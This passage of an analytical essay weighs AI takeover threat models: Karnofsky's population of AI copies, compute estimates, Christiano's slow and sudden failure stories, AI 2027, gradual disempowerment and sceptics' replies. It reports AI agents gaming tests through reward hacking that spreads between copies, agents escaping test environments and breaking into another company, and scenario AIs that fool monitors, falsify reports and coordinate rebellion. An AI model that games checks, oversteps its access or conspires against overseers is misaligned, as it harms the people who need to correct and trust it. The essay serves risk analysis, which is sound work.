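| Karnofsky's, with Cotra's central running cost | 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| Kaplan's ceiling, with Karnofsky's running cost | 10^26 | 10^14 | 32,000 |
| Kaplan's ceiling, with a model that is cheaper to run | 10^26 | 10^13 | 320,000 |

The last row is plausible. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two operations per active parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10^13 operations per second.

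Kaplan's ceiling is also inexact. It includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, but Vladimir Nesov, another commenter there, pointed out that it covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more.

Thirty-two thousand copy-years is the work of one large company for a year. It could also be 384,000 copies working for a month, but in neither case would the AIs come close to outnumbering humanity. So the machines that trained one of today's models could not supply the population Karnofsky describes. But those machines are only a small part of the world's computing power, and a developer could run its AI on others as well. If a speculative project produced human-level AI, investors would probably pay for much more hardware, although rivals would bid for the same chips and governments might reserve some.

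Cheap training also makes Karnofsky's dry tinder more dangerous. One worry is that many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, while unmonitored clusters may soon be, or may already be, big enough to train a dangerous model.

### What existing chips could run

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated that OpenAI alone had the hardware to run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could do at the time.

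Li and Bye made a broader estimate for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The supply of fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so they estimated the number of chips from the memory that suppliers are likely to ship from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip can run at once, counting one continuously running session as one agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, as many as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so these agents would work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

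If those 33 million to 171 million agents ran for a year, they would supply between a tenth and a half of Karnofsky's 320 million copy-years, and at least a thousand times the 32,000 from one present training run. Karnofsky's figure was therefore not absurdly large, but he expected it from one developer's machines in 2036, while Li and Bye's estimate assumes three years of the whole world's chip production. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. An AI that controlled a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate could run 3 million to 17 million copies.

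The estimate also makes a hidden headquarters less plausible. Karnofsky suggested that a huge population of AIs could run in a relatively small space, possibly underground. With present chips and the most capable models, tens of millions of agents would need a large share of the AI hardware the world makes in three years, and people would notice it was missing.

This could change fairly soon. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the number of agents the chips can support grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a base that can run a million copies today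 could run about 170 million of the same quality in two years for the same money.

But these agents are not yet Karnofsky's human-level workers. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the kind of work its own staff do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the institute's standard for an employee. The same models outdo most people at mathematics and programming, but because they fall short of that standard, multiplying working hours by a hundred million overstates what they could accomplish without people to do what they can't.

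Even fully capable AI workers may not increase output in proportion to their number. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and combining their work could hold back millions of automated researchers. If an experiment takes a year, extra researchers can run more experiments at once but cannot learn the first result any sooner. Extra workers help most with tasks that divide easily, such as trading, writing software and looking for security flaws, and less with inventing and building the physical weapons that a war against humanity might require.

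### Bodies, warnings and governments

Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and pay for whatever else they needed. Many powerful people, such as generals and factory owners, also rely on others to do the physical work. But soldiers and employees can refuse an order once they understand what it is for, so an AI that relied on people would have to keep most of them ignorant of its aims. An AI with enough robots would not have this problem, but it would first have to acquire them.

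Karnofsky expects warning signs, such as AIs caught lying or stealing, but doubts that they would be enough. In his account, most of the AIs behave well while they wait for an opportunity, like a population that avoids small, doomed uprisings until it has a real chance of overthrowing its government. People in civil wars have gone from "not fighting" to "fighting" quite suddenly.

The analogy is imperfect because a civil war divides people with competing interests, while an AI takeover would threaten nearly everyone. Humans would therefore have an unusually strong reason to unite against it, though they might still fail to, as they have with other global problems. Recent experience fits Karnofsky's expectation so far. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026, and Epoch AI reported that AI agents had attempted exploits on its website during another organisation's safety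 evaluation. Companies kept deploying AI, which may have been reasonable, since these incidents did little damage. But people may get used to such incidents if each one looks minor.

Some people expect rival AIs to keep one another in check, but Karnofsky thinks this would not help if the AIs were willing to side with one another against humans.

His 2036 scenario also includes very little politics. He describes a company that trains an AI, runs hundreds of millions of copies and puts them to work on research and making money, without considering what the United States and China would do meanwhile. At 2021 prices of about a dollar per 10^17 operations, his training run would have cost $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's yearly output. Computing has become cheaper since, but a project anywhere near that size would probably involve a government. A government that feared its rivals might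 use the copies to design weapons, run mines and watch its own population before it let them trade stocks. Its rivals, afraid of being left permanently behind, might steal the AI or attack the data centres before the AI was finished.

All this could get in the AIs' way. They would have less freedom to earn money, and soldiers would be guarding the computers. They would also face ordinary commercial obstacles. A firm that suddenly gained a million employees would struggle to organise them, and its inventions would still have to go through prototypes, trials and regulators before they earned anything.

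Yet a military race could also solve the AIs' hardest problem, which is getting a secure headquarters. To protect its AI from spies and missiles, a government might build computing centres far from cities, with their own power supply and guards to keep outsiders away. If the AI inside were misaligned, it would already have a headquarters defended by humans. The country that was behind in the race would also have less time to check whether its own AI was aligned. Geopolitics therefore makes Karnofsky's story less predictable without making it clearly safer.

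### Whether this is still human-level AI

David Udell asked a similar question in *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He considered a world in which more data and computing power make AI smarter only slowly, and recursive self-improvement stays out of reach for some time. AIs of about human ability would then exist for a while. Some people expect such AIs to be a fairly safe source of information about how to align more powerful ones, while others expect them to be deadly.

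Udell thought the answer depended on how dangerous a "supercolony" of emulated human minds, hypothetical copies of a person's brain running on computers, would be. The copies would all have the same values, so they might be extraordinarily good at cooperating, and they could run fast and in large numbers. He guessed that they could develop technology capable of killing everyone. He also noted that running many copies might take much less computing power than training a smarter successor, so an escaped AI could probably run many copies before it could train a successor. He therefore expected an escape to be fatal even if progress were slow.

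One reader of his post objected that this was no longer human-level AI, because a system equal to all of humanity, with perfect coordination, is "literally a superintelligence", whatever each copy can do alone. The disagreement is partly about words. A large enough group of average minds might far outdo the best humans at some tasks but not at others. A million competent mathematicians would prove more theorems than one genius, but they might all miss an idea the genius would have had.

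The same reader's more practical objection was that someone might train a human-level AI, at enormous expense, long before it could run at a decent pace. For decades, computers might run such an AI at only a fiftieth of human speed. At that speed, Karnofsky's 320 million copy-years would amount to 6.4 million human years of work. Present systems give this worry little support, since Li and Bye note that agents can already work much faster than humans, though the quality of their work varies.

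One reader argued that a single patient, charismatic and methodical AI with inhuman motives could plausibly kill everyone even if it never copied itself. He added that the lack of any human success isn't reassuring, because almost no human with those abilities has tried to destroy all of humanity. Another replied that plenty of such people have tried to wipe out some group of humans, and very few have managed it. Those people had armies and governments behind them, which suggests that human-level ability is rarely enough even with far better resources than an escaped AI would start with. This record is weaker evidence about what millions of copies could do together.

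### Whether the copies would act as one

Karnofsky assumes coordination at the outset, and without it his numbers mean much less. Humanity itself has eight billion members and seldom acts together.

Copies of an AI may cooperate better than people do. Copies of one model start with the same parameters, so they probably have similar aims and can predict one another well. If a copy cares about an outcome that any of the others could bring about, it also has less reason than a person to put its own survival ahead of the group's. But different instructions and memories can lead two copies to behave differently. Models from different developers may differ more, and if they pursue their goals single-mindedly, even a small difference in those goals could make them rivals.

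Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether reward hacking spreads among AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it, and instructed them not to cheat. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

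When the agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

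Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one agent in each network that cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Overall, 44 percent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

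These results matter for Karnofsky's argument because they show that copies can influence one another, so bad behaviour that appears in one copy may spread to others. A developer that tests a model alone could conclude that it nearly always follows a rule, and then find that a thousand copies working together often break it.

A shared habit of cheating still falls far short of a shared plan. Each of Vaid's agents could cheat alone and pass the test immediately, without having to trust the others, divide up the work or keep anything secret. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs have to behave well for months or years, passing up small gains, and then act together at the right time. An agent that cheats as soon as it sees how would be unsuited to this, since it would expose the others.

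The cheating also tended not to last. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference shrank to 39 percent against 32. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. A long conspiracy among AIs would have to survive many such handovers, unless training had given every copy the plan from the start.

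Even identical copies did not all behave the same way. After three rounds, 12 percent of agents cheated in networks where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30 percent where the honest agents kept quiet. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 percent of agents then cheated despite them. Models also differed. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. He studied only programming problems with a faulty test, so the models might rank differently when faced with another temptation.

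A plot could be harder to keep secret with more copies involved. If a million copies knew about it and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing it, the plot would stay secret only about 37 percent of the time. With 320 million copies, it would almost certainly come out. But copies of one model are not independent. Nearly all of them may stay silent if the model is disposed to, while testing a few hundred copies might be enough to discover a disposition to confess.

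## The view that humans would hand over the resources

In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs have to get hold of land, servers and weapons that humans would rather keep. In another version, humans voluntarily give the AIs control of such resources. Companies let AIs run factories because it is cheaper, and armies let them direct drones because people react too slowly. The AIs seize very little until late in the scenario, when humans depend on them too much to refuse.

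Paul Christiano had doubted that a single AI project could outrun the rest of the world, and in *What failure looks like* (2019) he described a catastrophe that could happen without any project doing so. He expected trouble after AI had spread widely, and thought it could come slowly, suddenly, or both. He wrote that the usual image of a powerful, malicious AI taking its creators by surprise was probably wrong.

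### A slow loss of control

The slow failure starts from the gap between what people can measure and what they care about. A machine-learning system improves by trying many actions and keeping the ones that score well, so it is best at goals that someone can score quickly. If the goal is to get Bob to vote for Alice, the system can try different ways of persuading him and see which work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

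Christiano expects measurable goals to displace harder-to-measure ones more and more often. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Automated law enforcement would reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors' fortunes would grow on paper while their AI advisers misled them about what the money achieved. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually that job would become too complicated for them, so AIs would do it, again by pursuing something measurable.

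This scenario doesn't require any AI to want power or anyone to die. People really would get richer for a time, and thoughtful observers would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Christiano admits that in the short term the scenario would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Institutions have always pursued bad measures of success, and people have often corrected them, so his pessimism depends on human reasoning falling too far behind to make the corrections.

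### A sudden failure of many systems

The sudden failure involves AIs that do seek influence. Developers train an AI by searching through many possible ways of behaving and keeping those that perform well. A system that sought influence would also perform well, because that would gain it more influence. Christiano didn't know how often the search would produce such systems. They could be common, since many different goals lead to influence-seeking and few match what the developers intended. But developers modify their systems gradually, so an AI might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to fake having them. Still, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

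Tests might make matters worse. If developers give more responsibility to AIs that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain responsibility. Some AIs would still misbehave openly, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But if people were good at stopping these small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into doing more.

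Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack puts the system under strain. A few AIs go wrong, which makes the crisis worse and pushes others into conditions unlike their training. Once humans can no longer recover, the influence-seekers have more to gain from securing power in the aftermath than from continuing to obey. The same thing could happen without any visible disaster. Military leaders might find that their automated forces ignore an order, and that the forces they send to deal with the problem ignore them too.

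*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) explains why many AIs might turn on humans at once. An AI that rebels alone will lose, because the others will stop it or report it. As in a coup, rebelling makes sense only for an AI that expects enough others to join.

Suppose a takeover needs the support of 60 percent of the AIs that run an economy, and each AI expects 10 percent to join. Each then does better by obeying. If a war weakens human control so much that 10 percent would be enough, the same expectation gives each AI reason to rebel, even though its goals haven't changed. Every AI that joins also makes success look more likely to the rest.

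This requires much less secrecy than Karnofsky's scenario, in which the AIs wait together for months or years before acting. It is closer to what Vaid observed, since his agents rarely cheated alone but usually cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. But those agents risked little by joining in, whereas an AI that joined a failed rebellion could lose everything it wanted.

Christiano put the chance of such outcomes in the tens of percent and expected clear experimental evidence beforehand if the danger was real. He also warned that developers could misuse that evidence. If they train an AI not to repeat each small offence they catch, it may learn to behave well, or it may learn that an offence is worthwhile only when it is too big for humans to punish.

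### A world with no bad news

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is about a society that handles AI more competently than he expects ours to. AIs run factories, invest money, and design weapons and other AIs. Early on, they make alarming mistakes. An AI adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's communications to make everything look fine.

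People respond sensibly by adding cameras and satellites, auditing the auditors, and penalising AIs for any fraud discovered later. When criminals use drones to threaten people with robbery and kidnapping, new rules make the drones traceable to their owners, and the attacks stop. People become healthier and better educated, and many move into beautiful new homes.

All these safeguards train the AIs to prevent reports of trouble, which is the same as preventing trouble only as long as humans can check the reports. Before long, machines also build and maintain the sensors, and nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI. Some watchdogs still give warnings, but people can no longer distinguish real dangers from invented ones, so they stop listening.

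In the end the AIs disable the sensors, seize the data centres and fill the records with good news forever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and humans are "either dead or totally disempowered". These AIs attack people to stop them from spoiling the records, not to take the Earth's resources for some grand project.

Long before this, humans could still have shut everything down. But no country could do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant, and its own AIs could produce good forecasts of what would happen if it tried.

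### A robot economy built for a race

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a political story about this pressure. An American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival when its researchers find signs that its newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials reviews the worrying but inconclusive evidence and votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

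Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup immediately, but humans might still switch it off, so it decides to make itself indispensable first. It gives officials better advice than any human could, trades favours between politicians, and breaks the rules only when it is extremely sure it won't be caught. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but American leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning.

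Agent-5 then persuades American generals that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones where AIs plan production and most regulations don't apply. Investors supply trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high pay. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. When the AIs have enough robots to do without humans, they kill the humans.

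In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo described how such an economy could start. The owner of a superintelligence could buy car factories and convert them to make robots, much as governments converted factories in wartime. The owner could also hire millions of unskilled workers and have the AI coach them through every task by phone. Humans would therefore build most of the early equipment that later replaced them. They would have good reasons to do so, since the first country to build such an economy would gain enormous economic and military advantages.

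### Whether the handover needs self-improvement

In *AI 2027*, self-improvement comes before the factories. AIs take over AI research, and Agent-5 is already superhuman when it begins to lobby for more authority. Kokotajlo still expected this order in July 2026, when he recorded the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

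Even so, *AI 2027* says the story would make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is believable, because most of the people involved already want what Agent-5 suggests. The story would be harder to believe if Agent-5's engineering ability were similarly modest. The generals give up control because Agent-5 promises weapons that can resist anything China builds, and its factory designs are generations ahead of human ones. It also fools monitors that are much less capable than it is. A modestly superhuman AI would have less to offer and would find it harder to hide its intentions.

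The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent rapid self-improvement, and in the mid-2030s they pause at AIs that match top human experts in nearly every profession. These AIs still bring the economy close to doubling every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. If that is realistic, a society could hand over nearly all its work without an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even this plan carried roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

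Christiano's 2019 account fits slower progress better than fast progress. He thought that if AI improved fast enough, it would cause the same problems inside a laboratory before the rest of the world relied on it. His 2021 story, however, includes AIs designing AIs, over a period he guessed would last between 3 and 30 years. He thought the situation would be much less frightening if progress were slower, because people would have time to solve the problems.

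The handover seems to require AIs that run factories, investments and armies better than people do, but not AIs that keep improving themselves. Self-improvement would mainly make the change faster and harder to understand. Without it, people would have more time to notice what was happening, although their ability to manage without AI could also decline further in that time.

### Losing influence when no AI plans it

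*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control of the future even if no AI ever sought power. Each AI could do what its owner asked, and civilisation could still stop serving people.

They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60 percent of American output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of it, so companies mostly make what people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can resist. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them. If AIs did the work, generated the tax revenue and staffed the army, every government could be in that position. Citizens might still vote, but governments would have much less to fear from ignoring them.

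Fixing one part of this problem may make another part worse. A state could tax the profits of AI companies and support everyone who had lost a job, but people would then depend on a state that didn't depend on them. Early experience could also be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete.

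They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose the economy grows fortyfold while the human share falls from 100 percent to 5 percent. People's income then doubles. But if AI companies compete with farms for land and energy, and food becomes ten times as expensive, people can afford only a fifth as much food as before.

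The handover could kill people without any attack. AIs could outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, or companies could stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive.

Losing their wages would not kill everyone, though. Many people own land, shares or savings, governments can distribute food, and hungry people with no legal remedy can revolt. Humanity would go extinct only if nearly all these protections failed in every country. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that revolt could fail because AI surveillance and automated forces might let a state suppress unrest before it became a threat. If a government no longer needed its people and they could no longer overthrow it, they could starve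 through neglect alone. So gradual disempowerment could become deadly much more easily after AIs had replaced human police and soldiers than before.

### How much authority AIs have now

Present AIs have some influence over important decisions, but there is little sign that humans have given up the power to overrule them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Claude, Anthropic's AI, was helping to fight the war in Iran, but that is far short of commanding an army. He said that AIs were still very far from being able to win a civil war, although he thought they could get there in a couple of years on present trends.

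He also saw a struggle beginning between AI companies and the American government over who controls the technology. That struggle could speed up the handover if each side gave AIs more power to get ahead of the other. For now, it suggests that both sides think it still matters which humans are in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that algorithms already made some economic decisions about trading, logistics and product recommendations, while individual people made most of the rest. Workers' share of American output had been close to 60 percent for over a century. That is some evidence against an economic handover so far, but the share could stay steady while companies prepared to automate, and under the model in which wages rise before they collapse, there would be no early warning from pay.

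Advice is a less obvious form of power. Kokotajlo described an experiment in which researchers asked Claude whether someone should take a better-paid job or one they cared about more. Claude recommended the better-paid job more often when it was at Anthropic than when it was at OpenAI, and was more likely to find papers that supported that choice. The effect was small and isn't evidence of a plot, but a slight bias could matter if millions of voters relied on the same AI to explain the news.

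In 2023, Christiano proposed a test for infrastructure by asking what would happen if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned against humanity at once. He thought people would probably be fine, though he did not find it totally obvious. AI agents have since become far more capable, so the damage would be greater now.

OpenAI's runaway agents are evidence about a different danger, that AIs might take access nobody gave them. The agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and notified OpenAI, so in this case humans could still discover what the AIs were doing and respond.

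### Whether people could take control back

If humans hand over control step by step, they can presumably stop or go back at any step. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave this out. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. They also depict a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people form movements, pass laws and fight over new technology. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

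Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. That example is less discouraging than they imply, since many governments eventually restricted smoking. Jedlička's criticism also applies less well to Christiano, whose 2021 story includes many reforms that succeed at first but eventually fail because AIs maintain the safeguards meant to restrain AIs.

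Jedlička also does not think that opposition would make the transition peaceful. He expects that the prospect of very advanced AI could by itself cause major social conflict. Early conflict might stop the handover, but if it came after AIs were running armies and power grids, the sudden failure Christiano describes could begin during that crisis.

The usual argument against expecting restraint is that rivals would take advantage of it. A company that makes a human approve every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and Christiano expected states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. Kokotajlo's discussion of American policy suggests there might be little room for restraint. If the United States is only a few months ahead of China and is determined to stay ahead, its safety rules can delay it by no more than those few months.

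But this answer assumes that handing power to AIs benefits whoever does it. A country that gives its army to a misaligned AI may lose it, and a government that fully believed this would have little reason to race. Kokotajlo makes a similar point by comparing AIs to nuclear weapons. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on their owners under current conditions, while nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode on theirs. So competition forces a handover mainly when leaders doubt the danger or expect to control it. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leader is frightened enough to offer a deal, but the Americans refuse because they think they can win.

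Even if leaders on both sides were frightened, they would still have to trust each other. According to 80,000 Hours, the plan in *AI 2040* relies on the fact that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres, which countries could declare and inspect. Verification might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Each side could also build new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a war. For example, American ones could be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. *AI 2040* gives something like this plan a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

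Under such an arrangement, humans could physically reverse the handover, but doing so would become more painful every year. Once only 8 percent of Americans had jobs, a government that gave up its new data centres would also lose most of its workforce.

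## The view that gradual progress would keep humans in charge

Many people who expect AI to become very powerful still think humans will stay in charge, as long as AI improves over years, with many organisations building it and learning to use it along the way. In their view, intelligence alone doesn't give anyone control of factories or armies, small failures will come before large ones, and every powerful AI will have rivals.

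Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. They collected 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that the two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is an optimist. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks nobody could control a superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. If there is no intelligence explosion, LeCun is largely right about speed, and the dispute is mainly about recovery.

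### Intelligence and power

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), disputes the history behind a common argument that a more intelligent AI would dominate humans because humans dominate other animals through greater intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge and tools that earlier people built up, and from the banks and communication networks through which millions of strangers cooperate. Humans were hardly more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, so accumulated knowledge seems to have mattered more than intelligence.

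If that is right, an AI slightly cleverer than any human probably could not outdo a human society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. An AI somewhat better than von Neumann could save such a project a good deal of effort, but it could not replace everyone else.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar complaint about films in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, 2024). *The Imitation Game* shows Alan Turing and about six mathematicians designing, building and running the machine that broke German codes. Thousands of people actually worked at Bletchley Park, and by the end of the war hundreds of women were operating dozens of the machines.

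Differences between people seem to support this view too. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than an average person, and she notes that Mensa, the club for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. But this is weak evidence about AI, because an AI could work without sleep and run as a million copies, which no person can do.

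Her argument about ownership is better. A brilliant employee can save their salary and may be running the company in twenty years, but an AI's earnings go to its owner. The AI has no vote and no property, and people have good reason not to trust it. So even an AI might gain very little power by doing outstanding work.

She also doubts that there is always much room to improve on human performance. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than we can. In a contest, improvements on the two sides may cancel out, as when brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers.

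The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this distinction between intelligence and power into a general theory in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They divide intelligence into capability, roughly how well a system can perform tasks, and power, roughly how much it can change its surroundings (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep most of the power, and they think controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs.

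In September 2025 they restated the argument in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. An AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, and deployment takes time. A company has to turn a model into a useful product. People then have to learn to work with it, and organisations or laws may have to change, which can take decades. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are now obvious.

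Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement in their original essay, because they think it would make little difference. They argue that many limits on an AI's power, such as regulations, budgets and the time an experiment takes, are outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. If they are right, the same limits would restrain an AI that human engineers had improved. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make a similar point in *AI as Social Technology*, scorning writers who treat advanced AI as an "alkahest", the alchemists' universal solvent, which will dissolve human institutions.

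The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years and become capable enough to make all such calculations irrelevant. This reply depends on the loop, so someone who thinks AI would be dangerous without it needs a different answer.

One possible answer is that limits outside the AI last only as long as people maintain them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits are external "and should be", and they call their view a prescription as well as a prediction. In Christiano's stories, people remove the limits themselves because an automated factory or army is more useful with fewer of them, so the AI doesn't have to overcome them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies.

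Another answer is that there would be a great many AIs. Grace agrees that the total amount of thinking matters. She thinks AIs that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Li and Bye's estimate was equivalent to at least 140 million full-time employees, over a thousand times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. Grace also guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another. So her argument is a serious problem for stories about a single, slightly superhuman AI, but a less serious one for Karnofsky's. But his AIs would still have to be working for themselves, and most of their labour would normally go to their owners.

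Grace rewrote the standard argument for AI catastrophe to be about corporations, and most of it still made sense. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and can do things no individual could. Their goals differ slightly from everyone else's, yet they haven't destroyed humanity. She allows that this may be because corporations are made of people, who need food and clean air and can resign or go to the police. A company run entirely by AIs would have no such employees, so the record of ordinary companies is only partly reassuring.

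### What the sceptics thought AI could not do

Some sceptical arguments relied on weaknesses that AI no longer has. In 2024, Lee observed that the software in Waymo's self-driving cars forgot everything at the end of each ride and that ChatGPT started fresh with every conversation. He could not think of a powerful AI system that worked differently. He imagined a science chatbot telling its user that hacking into someone else's data centre would speed up an experiment, and he saw no reason why anyone would give the chatbot the power to do the hacking itself. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had meant to give them that power.

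In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. That reason for optimism has largely gone, because companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

She also noted an exception to her argument about the Manhattan Project. If the best mathematician alive can't solve a certain problem, humanity can't solve it either. An AI only slightly better than that mathematician might solve it, and would then have surpassed all of society at that task. So a modestly superhuman AI could overtake humanity quickly in fields where progress depends on a few exceptional minds. Looking for weaknesses in software may be one of these fields, but building an army isn't, and neither is medicine, where progress has to wait for trial results.

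Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to do meaningfully better than trained teams of humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are still unsettled. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that there was no evolutionary pressure for our ancestors to become perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability includes the tools people use, and that a skilled team with simple software may already be close to the best possible forecast, because the remaining error is due to chance. If they are wrong about persuasion, AIs could gain human allies much more easily.

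Their main argument doesn't depend on either prediction. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep improving quickly, so they warned readers not to treat a disappointing new model as evidence for their view or a breakthrough as evidence against it. Proving a famous theorem doesn't give an AI a bank account or the right to sign contracts, so the arguments about ownership, law and institutions are as strong as they were before 2026. However, those arguments apply only to AIs that stay within those institutions.

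Lee also expects people to keep deciding on strategy while AI handles the details, just as a passenger can choose the destination without approving every turn of the steering wheel. He doesn't think the AI's reasoning would be too deep for them to follow, since Turing managed to explain his machine to officials and teach his methods to other codebreakers. A reader replied that companies and countries would still have to follow the AI's advice, whether or not they understood it, because competitors who followed it would otherwise beat them. This pressure drives the handover that Christiano describes, and it would exist even if every AI officially remained an adviser.

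### Small failures before large ones

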